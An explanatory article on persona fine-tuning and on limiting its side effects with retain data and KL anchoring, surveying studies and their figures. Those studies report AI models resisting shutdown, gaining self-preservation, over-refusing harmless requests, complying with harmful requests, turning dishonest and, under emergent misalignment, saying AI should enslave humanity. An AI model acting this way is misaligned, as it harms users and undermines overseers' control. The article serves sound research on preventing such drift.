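# Retain Data and KL Anchoring to a Reference Model in Persona Fine-Tuning

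## What persona fine-tuning is and what else it changes

Persona fine-tuning further trains a language model to give it a chosen character, trait or value, such as warmth, dry humour or a concern for animals. The trait the developer wants to change is called the target trait, and trait uptake is how strongly the trained model shows it where the developer wants it. This training usually changes other behaviour too. For instance, a model trained to be cooperative may start helping with harmful requests it used to refuse. Such unintended changes are called spillover, and retain data and KL anchoring are two methods of limiting them.

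AI companies call persona fine-tuning "character training". In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert defines it as the part of post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) that crafts a model's personality, values and manner of response. A user can get a similar effect by prompting a model to talk like a burnt-out employee, but the effect lasts only as long as the prompt is there. Character training changes the model's weights, so the new persona becomes the default. Lambert recounts in the lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* that Anthropic made it an explicit stage with Claude 3. Little had been published on it by mid-2026.

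### The training methods

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make a set of example answers more probable. Its loss, called cross-entropy, is the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the tokens of the example answer. The loss is zero only when the model assigns probability 1 to each of those tokens.

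Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It compares the model with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before the fine-tuning, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. Only the gap between the two answers counts. The loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, so long as the rejected one drops faster, and for that reason developers often add a term that rewards the chosen answer directly.

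Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights unchanged and train small matrices that are added to them. Switching the adapters off restores the reference model, so comparing the two doesn't require keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

### Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete example of persona fine-tuning and is the first open implementation, released with its code, data and trained models. Each persona begins as a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona. Ten of the personas are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving and "flourishing" (candid and putting humanity's good first), and the eleventh is a misaligned one that hides bad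 advice under a helpful manner. Maiya and colleagues trained each persona into three small assistant models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The DPO stage comes first. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a list of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student model answers the same prompts without the constitution. The teacher's answers are used as the chosen responses and the student's as the rejected ones. Some prompts come from LIMA, a general instruction dataset, and the rest are new prompts written to bring out the trait. The training data leave out the teacher's system prompt, so the student learns to act in character without being told to.

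The loss at this stage also includes a cross-entropy term on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.1, and a per-token KL penalty, which discourages the model's next-token probabilities from moving away from the reference model's. Maiya and colleagues include the penalty "for stability". So the first open recipe for character training already contains a form of KL anchoring. How much the penalty contributes is unknown, because the paper compares its models with prompting, activation steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state as it runs) and the DPO stage alone, but not with the same recipe without the penalty.

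In the introspection stage, the model writes its own training data. It answers ten reflective prompts a thousand times each, including requests for a letter to an earlier version of itself and for a Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then run one pass of SFT over these 12,000 transcripts. The transcripts are on-policy data, meaning that the model in training or its reference copy generated them, not people or other models. Lambert, a co-author, credits them in the newsletter Interconnects with giving the models a robust and pleasant character.

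In one test of that robustness, the untrained model writes the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continues after "Tell me more". A classifier then guesses which of the eleven personas wrote the continuation. For the Llama models, the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) is 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. The score rises from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. Qwen's lower scores fit Lambert's remark that its built-in personality is more rigid and harder to edit out.

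Maiya and colleagues measure persona uptake through revealed preferences, because models' descriptions of their own character match their behaviour only weakly. In the system prompt, they give the model two traits drawn at random from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tell it to adopt one for the whole conversation without revealing which. The model answers a real user's question, and a judge model decides which trait the answer shows. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A trait gains points each time the model picks it over another, and gains more for beating a highly rated one. Subtracting the ratings before training from those after it shows which traits the model came to favour more or less.

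Persona fine-tuning changed many traits. The loving and flourishing constitutions both reduced arrogance and similar traits, and the flourishing constitution also shifted models towards ethics and away from sycophancy. The misaligned constitution made models more argumentative and less remorseful. Before training, the three models' trait rankings differed considerably, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Training on the loving constitution raised the correlation to 0.87, making the models' characters much more similar.

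Maiya and colleagues count this as a success, a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its letter. It equally measures how broadly a list of ten statements affects a model's traits. A fall in "arrogant" is uptake if the developer wanted it and spillover if not, and the ratings can't be used to tell which. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GLM 4.5 Air is both the teacher that wrote the chosen answers and the judge of the results.

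To measure capabilities, they tested three of the eleven personas on five standard benchmarks. The table shows results for two: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model selects true statements over common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

| Model and benchmark (%) | Before | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
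| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade capability, except with the misaligned persona, where the degradation may be intended because the constitution tells the model to give misleading answers. This is roughly right for Llama and Gemma, but Qwen loses about seven points on TruthfulQA under both benign personas, with standard errors near one point, and gains more than ten on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense pronoun resolution. They suggest that the small overall effect could come from the method, from LoRA, or from something they have not accounted for.

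### What happens to the other traits

A paper at the ICML 2026 conference, *Side Effects of Character Training*, scores each of eleven character-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B against every constitution. The scoring method, EigenBench, has models answer moral dilemmas and judge one another's answers against a constitution. It then converts the judgements into Elo-style scores, in which a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the underlying score. Training on a constitution raised the model's Elo-style score on that constitution by 156 points on average, which is about a 2.5-fold increase in the underlying score.

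The most uniform off-target effect was on scores for goodness (another name for the flourishing constitution). Training on any other persona, even the loving one, lowered these scores, and training on goodness itself raised them by only 15 points. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests saturation as the most likely explanation. Qwen's makers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so further training tends to make it less so. The oddest result was that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Prompting Qwen to be sarcastic, without training it, did not have this effect.

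These results come from one small model and one set of dilemmas, and a misaligned model may be a bad judge of anything, including misalignment. The training setup is also not quite clear. According to the methods section, the adapters come from the release by Maiya and colleagues, but the appendix lists different LoRA settings. If they are the released adapters, the spillover happened even with a KL penalty in the loss.

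Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, cover more traits and more ways of inducing them. They chose 24 traits, from agreeableness and honesty to power-seeking and risk affinity, and raised each in turn by four methods:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait;
- eight worked examples placed in the prompt;
- SFT on 50 demonstrations;
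- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces the better ones, here with a judge's score for the trait as the reward.

After each run, they scored the model on all 24 traits. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model (the text predictor before post-training) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method was possible on every model.

Hunter and colleagues measure shifts in a unit called logit-z. They have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, convert the score s into a fraction q = (s + 0.5)/101, and take its logit, log(q/(1 − q)), which stretches the two ends of the scale. A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes about 2.2, and 99 becomes about 4.2, so the climb from 90 to 99 counts for nearly as much as the climb from 50 to 90. They average the logits over the test prompts and divide by the standard deviation of the per-prompt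 logits, taken over the original model and all the versions altered by the same method. A shift of +1 means that the average logit rose by one such standard deviation. It does not correspond to a fixed number of judge points or a percentage of requests.

In the 237 runs that successfully moved their target trait, the other 23 traits moved on average 0.27 times as much as the target (the median across runs), counting movement in either direction. The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and every model. Runs with stronger uptake of the target trait also tended to change the other traits more (a rank correlation of 0.45).

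Some of the individual effects are concerning. SFT on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 logit-z, averaged over the three models and positive in all of them. The compliance test measures whether the model gives usable help to someone who wants to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group. The same training lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each and raised punitiveness by 0.62. A tendency to cooperate with everybody, bad actors included, might explain the added compliance but not these other changes. The largest concerning effect came from training a model to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10.

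Part of this is drift, the spillover that appears whichever trait is trained. Hunter and colleagues estimate drift in a trait by averaging its shift over all the SFT runs that targeted other traits. For Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. The 0.84 for cooperation is an average over three models, so one cannot subtract the 0.56 from it, but a good share of the effect on Qwen3.5-9B is probably drift. SFT on neutral data designed to teach no trait moved that model in the same directions, by smaller amounts.

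Across the 24 traits, the direction of the drift correlates at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B's base model and Qwen3.5-9B itself. The correlation is still 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning on almost anything therefore seems to undo some of the effects of post-training. If that is right, a method that keeps the model near its reference copy has the correct target, at least for this part of the problem. The evidence comes from one model, the only one in the study that could be compared with its own base.

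Other weaknesses of the study affect how to interpret its results. Each combination of trait, method and model ran only once. The demonstrations never isolate one trait, since any natural answer carries hints of several. In an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model's traits shifted strongly towards those of Qwen3-8B when Qwen3-8B had written the training answers (a correlation of 0.90), but the match was no better than chance when Nemotron had written them. Some of the apparent spillover from a trait may therefore come from the traits of the model that wrote the answers.

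### Emergent misalignment

The most studied kind of spillover came from fine-tuning on a narrow task rather than from character training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and got harmful behaviour unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary of the work, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

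Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The harm in the examples seems to matter, since *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching purposes, did not show the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the better-known loss of refusals, in which a fine-tuned model merely agrees to requests it would once have declined. It also reports that the kind of misalignment depends on the training data: insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, and bad advice produces directly harmful recommendations. Why such narrow training has such broad effects is still disputed.

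Much of the research on retain data and KL penalties uses models trained on bad code or bad medical advice, because the damage is large and easy to detect. Results from these models may not apply to a model trained to be warm or funny.

Ordinary-looking data can have side effects too, and people are bad at predicting them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that read like normal post-training data but induce some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 of them. In tests on a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers identified the induced behaviour in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Because the search selected for surprise, we can't tell from it how common such datasets are in practice, but they do occur.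 Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Predicting a whole profile of traits is even harder. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast SFT spillover, its forecasts correlated with the measured results at only about 0.35. Developers who have to list in advance every behaviour they want to protect will therefore miss some.

### The "Nerdy" personality

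OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, which offered users a choice of personalities. One of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt asking for a playful, knowledgeable mentor. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff traced the increase. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

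The cause was the reward OpenAI used to train the personality by reinforcement learning, which was meant to encourage a nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. That explains the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, the only condition where the reward applied. But the creature words also became more common in samples generated without that prompt, rising during training by nearly the same relative proportion from a lower starting point.

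OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of those outputs then became SFT data, and training on them reinforced the tic. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress those words.

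Mentions of goblins are harmless, but the case is useful because a verbal tic is easy to count and because OpenAI had tried to confine the style to one setting. A shift in honesty could have spread the same way, with no strange word for users to notice.

### Three aims

Discussions of "preserving behaviour" often run together three aims that call for different tests and different training data.

A model keeps its capabilities if it can still solve the problems it could solve before training, which benchmarks such as MMLU measure. These benchmarks barely measure whether it keeps its other traits, such as whether a model trained to be funny stays as honest, careful and willing to refuse as it was. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, the loving version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.4 on MMLU, against 74.1 before training, while the loving Qwen in *Side Effects of Character Training* declined in goodness.

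Containment means keeping the trait out of certain contexts, which OpenAI failed to do. A developer might want a playful voice in casual chat but a plain one in legal drafting, so the test has to compare the same model across settings. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies what determines how far a behaviour spreads beyond the context it was trained in, focusing on how the persona evoked by that context relates to the model's default persona. A developer who wants the trait everywhere doesn't need containment, and training the model to stay unchanged on ordinary chat would then make the trait harder to instil.

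Two methods serve these aims. The first mixes retain data into the training set. These data pair preservation prompts, which are inputs on which the model should keep behaving like the reference model, with the answers it should keep giving. The second, KL anchoring, adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the reference model's.

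## Mixing preservation examples into the training data

If a developer fine-tunes a model only on in-character answers, the loss does not penalise damage to other behaviour. Mixing in retain data adds that penalty, because a weight change that makes the model worse on the retain examples then raises the loss.

### The procedure

The developer first chooses preservation prompts, such as everyday questions, coding tasks or harmful requests that the model should refuse. Some of them should stay out of the training set, because the model can answer the training prompts well and still lose the behaviour on new ones.

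Each preservation prompt needs an answer. The developer can take answers from the original model's training data, if those data are public, or generate them with the reference model. Another model or a person could write them instead, but the model being trained would then pick up that writer's habits.

The next choice is how much retain data to add, which papers report either as a ratio of persona to retain examples or as a share of the whole mix. With 10,000 persona examples and 500 retain examples, the ratio is 1:0.05 and the retain share is 500/10,500, or 4.8%. The two figures are close for small retain sets, but a one-third share takes 5,000 retain examples, a ratio of 1:0.5, and makes the dataset 50% larger. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested benign instruction data as a defence against emergent misalignment at shares from 1% to 33%, the largest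 of which made the dataset about 50% larger. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that training time grows in proportion to the added examples.

The simplest way to interleave the two sets is to shuffle them together. In batches of 32, the example above gives an average of 1.5 retain examples per batch, but about one batch in five contains none. Reserving one or two places in every batch for retain examples avoids this. The developer can also alternate whole batches, in this example with one retain batch after every twenty persona batches. The model then moves towards the persona for twenty steps before a retain batch pulls it back.

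The last step is to weight the loss. The mixed objective is

L(θ) = L_persona(θ) + w · L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, each L on the right is the average cross-entropy per answer token, and w sets how much the retain data count. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) interprets mixing in pretraining text the same way, as adding a regulariser (a term that discourages overfitting) to the fine-tuning loss. In a DPO run, the retain data can be preference pairs with the ordinary answer as the chosen response and the in-character answer as the rejected one.

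### Examples, tokens and weights

Shuffling the retain and persona data together implicitly sets w, the weight on the retain loss relative to the persona loss. If the trainer averages the loss over all answer tokens, w is roughly the number of retain tokens divided by the number of persona tokens, so it depends on how long the answers are.

Suppose the 10,000 persona answers average 400 tokens, or four million tokens in total. The table shows how much 500 retain examples contribute at three lengths, and how that changes if the developer multiplies their loss by ten.

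| Retain answers | Mean length (tokens) | Share of examples | Share of tokens | Share of tokens at tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 80 | 4.8% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Chat answers | 400 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| Worked solutions | 1,600 | 4.8% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

"5% retain data" can mean very different amounts of protection. Refusals are affected most because they are usually short. Weighting the refusals in this example by five would bring them back to 4.8%. Averaging the loss within each answer and then across answers avoids the problem by counting every example equally. Alternating whole batches also avoids it, because a batch of short refusals moves the model's weights about as much as a batch of long answers.

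Up-weighting retain examples adds no new information. Giving 500 examples ten times the weight produces the same average gradient as including ten copies of each. The model can memorise those 500 answers while its behaviour on other prompts drifts. Five thousand different prompts would take longer to train on but would cover far more behaviour. A high weight also makes training noisier, because one retain example can dominate its batch, and it reduces the persona data's share of each update.

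### In-character answers and reference answers

Whether general prompts preserve the reference model's behavior depends on the responses paired with them. If a developer is training a model to be sarcastic, a sarcastic answer to "How do I descale a kettle?" teaches the model to be sarcastic about household questions too, while the answer the reference model would have given teaches it to answer them without sarcasm. In Open Character Training, the teacher answered the general LIMA prompts in character, so these examples spread the trait.

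The choice of answers for the preservation examples depends on where the developer wants the trait to appear. A developer who wants the model to be sarcastic everywhere but still refuse harmful requests could train on sarcastic refusals. Plain refusals from the reference model would also preserve the refusal behavior, but they would teach the model to drop the sarcasm whenever it refuses.

If persona and retain examples answer the same kind of prompt differently, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two sets, cross-entropy is lowest when the model imitates each set in proportion to its weight. With 10,000 sarcastic and 500 plain answers of equal length, the model would answer sarcastically about 95% of the time and plainly otherwise. To confine a trait to certain prompts, the retain prompts have to differ from the persona prompts in a way the model can detect.

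### History

Retain data address a problem much older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network that learns a second task can lose the ability to do the first, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning, where one model learns a sequence of tasks, responded with replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

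OpenAI used a form of it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a reinforcement-learning objective that adds up

reward − β · log( p(answer) / p_ref(answer) ) + γ · log p(pretraining text),

with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The middle term is a KL penalty and the last one is replay. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, and added the two gradients together before updating the weights. The KL penalty was already in place when the team found that the model had become worse at reading-comprehension benchmarks such as DROP and SQuAD, and they added the pretraining text to repair this. The penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, so text of other kinds had no such protection.

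*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and used the mixture to fine-tune LLaMA and Falcon models. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with little loss on standard benchmarks. Larger amounts made them refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. The examples taught LLaMA a new behaviour, because it was a raw text predictor with no refusal training to preserve. Even so, the over-refusal suggests that a retain set containing only refusals could make a model refuse harmless requests.

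Replay may also help the model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting of generic web text and, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, also found that it made the new data up to 2.06 times as efficient. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying text the model generated itself makes it possible to train in fewer steps at a high learning rate without the forgetting that such rates normally cause.

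### Jupiter-N

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a recipe that combines original and self-generated data. Locai Labs fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, to work in a computer terminal, speak Welsh and know British customs. The resulting model, Jupiter-N, also has a new identity, which makes the project similar to persona fine-tuning.

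The recipe has three replay sets. The first contains the unmodified Nemotron's answers to chat and instruction-following prompts, generated with reasoning mode sometimes on and sometimes off so that the fine-tuned model keeps both modes. The second contains longer reasoning traces from the same model, and the third is a sample of Nemotron's original post-training data. Drayson shuffled all nine datasets together, trained LoRA adapters on them for one pass, and computed the loss only on the assistant's tokens.

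| Data | Examples | Tokens (millions) | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replay from Nemotron | 8,200 | 13.3 | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning traces from Nemotron | 2,060 | 3.3 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Original post-training data | 15,000 | 52.0 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| Terminal tasks | 30,000 | 595.9 | 25.8% | 83.7% |
| Welsh, British culture and identity | 60,910 | 47.3 | 52.4% | 6.6% |

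Replay makes up 22% of the examples but less than 10% of the tokens. Its share of the loss is harder to work out because the token counts include more than the assistant's answers, and because training used sequences of 2,048 tokens while the average terminal task is almost 20,000 tokens long. If the trainer cut long tasks off at 2,048 tokens, replay's share of the loss was much more than 10%.

Nemotron generated the identity data by answering questions about itself with a system prompt describing Jupiter-N, which Drayson removed before training. Training on these in-character answers changes how the model describes itself. Nemotron also wrote the chat replay, but as itself, and these reference answers preserve the model's ordinary conversation.

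Jupiter-N improved on its targets without getting worse elsewhere. It solved 52.7% of a set of terminal tasks, up from 43.6%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 93.6% to 94.0%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, its harm score fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning off.

Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so it is unclear how much of this is due to replay. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, fine-tuning lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7 to 86.1 without synthetic replay and to 88.2 with it. Replay did not help on GSM8K, where the score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without it and to 81.1 with it. Drayson changed other settings between these runs and warns against reading them as controlled comparisons. The low learning rate and the LoRA adapters may also have limited the damage.

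### Web text and the traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for side effects inside the model. They studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known unusual behaviour, often to test methods of detecting it. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the differences between their internal activations over the first five tokens.

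These differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes, the differences decoded into words such as "Culinary". An AI agent that could see such readings and ask the models five questions identified the broad training topic for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could ask fifty questions but saw no readings identified it for 39%.

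Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction that reveals this bias with those of the original model. Removing the bias this way raised the loss on the training documents and, in two of three models, lowered it on ordinary text.

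Adding unrelated text to the training data should make a constant bias less useful to the model. An experiment tested this in three models with one to two billion parameters, keeping 40,000 false-fact documents fixed and adding up to 80,000 samples of C4, a collection of web text. Adding only 4,000 samples, a ratio of 1:0.1, made the traces much weaker. At 1:1, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic.

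In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at 1:0.1, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without stopping the model from learning what it is meant to learn.

Weaker uptake may explain part of the improvement. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted training so that mixed and unmixed models showed the target behaviour about equally often. They then tried to detect it with activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations. Across eight comparisons, mixing at 1:1 made detection harder in two, easier in two and made no difference in four. This suggests that mixing doesn't reliably remove the traces, though it isn't a failed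 replication of Minder and colleagues' result, because the models and detection method differ.

### The cost of mixing in chat

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured drawbacks that the earlier work had not. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make one of three biased medical choices: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Each bias had 1,500 training examples, plus 500 in which the patient belonged to another group and the correct answer was the original one.

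They trained with SFT and with DPO, each with and without general chat data mixed in at a 1:1 ratio. The chat data came from Dolci, the instruction data for the OLMo 3 models. They then kept only the models that had learned the bias and compared them with the original Llama. A judge model rated chat quality from the answers to a set of test conversations. To measure naturalness, another judge tried to distinguish the trained model's written reasoning on math problems from the original's. A score of 1 means no measurable loss, and a naturalness score of 0.8 means the judge was right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each cell in the table lists the age, race and gender biases in that order.

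| Recipe | Chat quality | Naturalness of reasoning | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.79 |
| SFT with chat | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.86 / 0.96 |
| DPO | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.99 / 0.96 |
| DPO with chat | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.98 |
| DPO with averaged weights | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.97 |

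Chat mixing made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. Under SFT it also lowered chat quality for two of the three biases, although only three mixed models per bias had learned those two well enough to be counted. Under DPO, chat quality and medical accuracy both rose slightly. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat unless there is another reason to.

The damage came from the style of the chat data. Dolci answers use many bullet points, and after DPO with Dolci, the share of Llama's mathematics reasoning that contained bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. When Wang and colleagues instead used UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with shorter answers, the reasoning fell to half its original number of lines. Training on Dolci alone, with no medical data, reduced naturalness about as much as training on the mixture did.

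None of these chat answers came from the Llama model being trained. They taught it a chat style other than its own, so they were not retain data in the strict sense. An obvious remedy, which this experiment did not include, is to have the reference model answer the chat prompts. The 500 examples with other patients come closer to retain data, since they teach the model where the bias should not apply. Every recipe in the table included them, and Wang and colleagues found that they helped confine the bias to the intended patients.

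Older model organisms give stronger evidence against web text. Wang and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 2B that another team had trained to give yes-or-no advice on buying cars. The original model scored 7.5 out of 10 for chat quality. Training on the car data alone reduced this to between 6.4 and 6.7 for the simpler decision rules. The scores were 5.8 to 6.0 with Dolci mixed in and 4.6 to 4.7 with web text. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss. The models trained with web text scored slightly higher on it than those trained on car data alone. The results with mixed data come from one model per setting, but the drop is large.

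Minder and colleagues measured whether mixing in web text hides the training topic, while Wang and colleagues measured how mixing changes the model's answers, so their findings are mostly compatible. The medical models had almost no readable traces of their training topic, so mixing had almost nothing to remove. The evidence on whether mixing removes traces is conflicting. Wang and colleagues examined two of Szablewski's sets of models trained on synthetic documents. Mixing in C4 at 1:1 cut the share of decoded words that revealed an Italian-food preference from 4.6% to 0.3%, but the share that revealed false facts about cakes rose from 22.5% to 25.2%.

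Chat data also helped keep DPO from breaking the models. Without the extra loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer, DPO broke many of the medical models, and 43% of the responses from the age-bias models contained no readable answer. Mixing in chat data cut this to 3%, while adding the loss term without any chat data cut it to 0.5%.

### Averaging the weights

Wang and colleagues prefer to train on the target behaviour first and then move the weights part of the way back to the original:

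W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained.

A developer can average the weights of the original and trained models, where q is the trained model's share, so q = 1 gives the trained model and q = 0 gives the original. With LoRA adapters, averaging means multiplying the adapters' contribution by q, so the developer can try many values of q without retraining.

One DPO model with the age bias chose the biased answer on 72% of the relevant test questions at q = 1 and on about as many at q = 0.8. The rate fell below the 60% that Wang and colleagues required only when q was 0.6 or lower. Shrinking the weight change also reduced the side effects, raising relative medical accuracy from 0.82 to as much as 0.97 and making the reasoning indistinguishable from the original model's.

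The gains were smaller across all the models. A combined score over five measures rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. These were the best combined scores of any recipe, but DPO with chat had higher medical accuracy for all three biases. Most of the averaged models failed the behaviour test, so a developer has to search for a good q and check the trait at each value. For the age bias, 13 of 135 averaged models passed, compared with 8 of 36 ordinary DPO models.

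Averaging also treats every part of the weight change alike, so the developer can't use it to protect refusals more than, say, tone. It needs no preservation prompts, which is useful when the developer can't predict what will go wrong. But it doesn't help if a trait fades as quickly as its side effects.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 to SFT. None of the preservation measures improved beyond noise, although more runs learned the age and race biases with the penalty (three for each bias) than without it (one for each). With so few successful runs, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. They also applied the penalty to the answers used to teach the bias, rather than to a separate set of preservation prompts.

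## How the KL penalty works and where it is measured

A KL penalty trains the model to keep the probabilities it gives to every possible next token close to the reference model's, whereas a retain example trains it on a single written answer. The developer has to choose the text on which to compare the two models, and that choice largely determines whether the penalty limits spillover or the target trait itself.

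### The definition

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the next token, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) · log( P(token) / Q(token) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if P and Q agree on every token and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

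Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. From the reference to the new model, the divergence is

0.7 · log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

Swapping the two models gives

0.5 · log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats.

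The full training loss is

L(θ) = L_persona(θ) + λ · K(θ),

where L_persona is the cross-entropy on the persona examples, K is the average KL per answer token on whatever text the developer has chosen, and λ is the anchoring strength. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

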